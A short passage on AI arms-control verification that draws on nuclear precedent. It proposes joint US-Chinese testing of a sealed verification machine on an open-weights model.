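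*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work before a political opportunity arises, and propose an exchange between verification experts. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good precedent. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later their governments ratified two treaties limiting the size of such explosions.

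An AI version could begin with a model whose weights are already public. American and Chinese engineers could test a sealed machine on it and try to break the machine's defences, and no firm would lose a secret if they succeeded.
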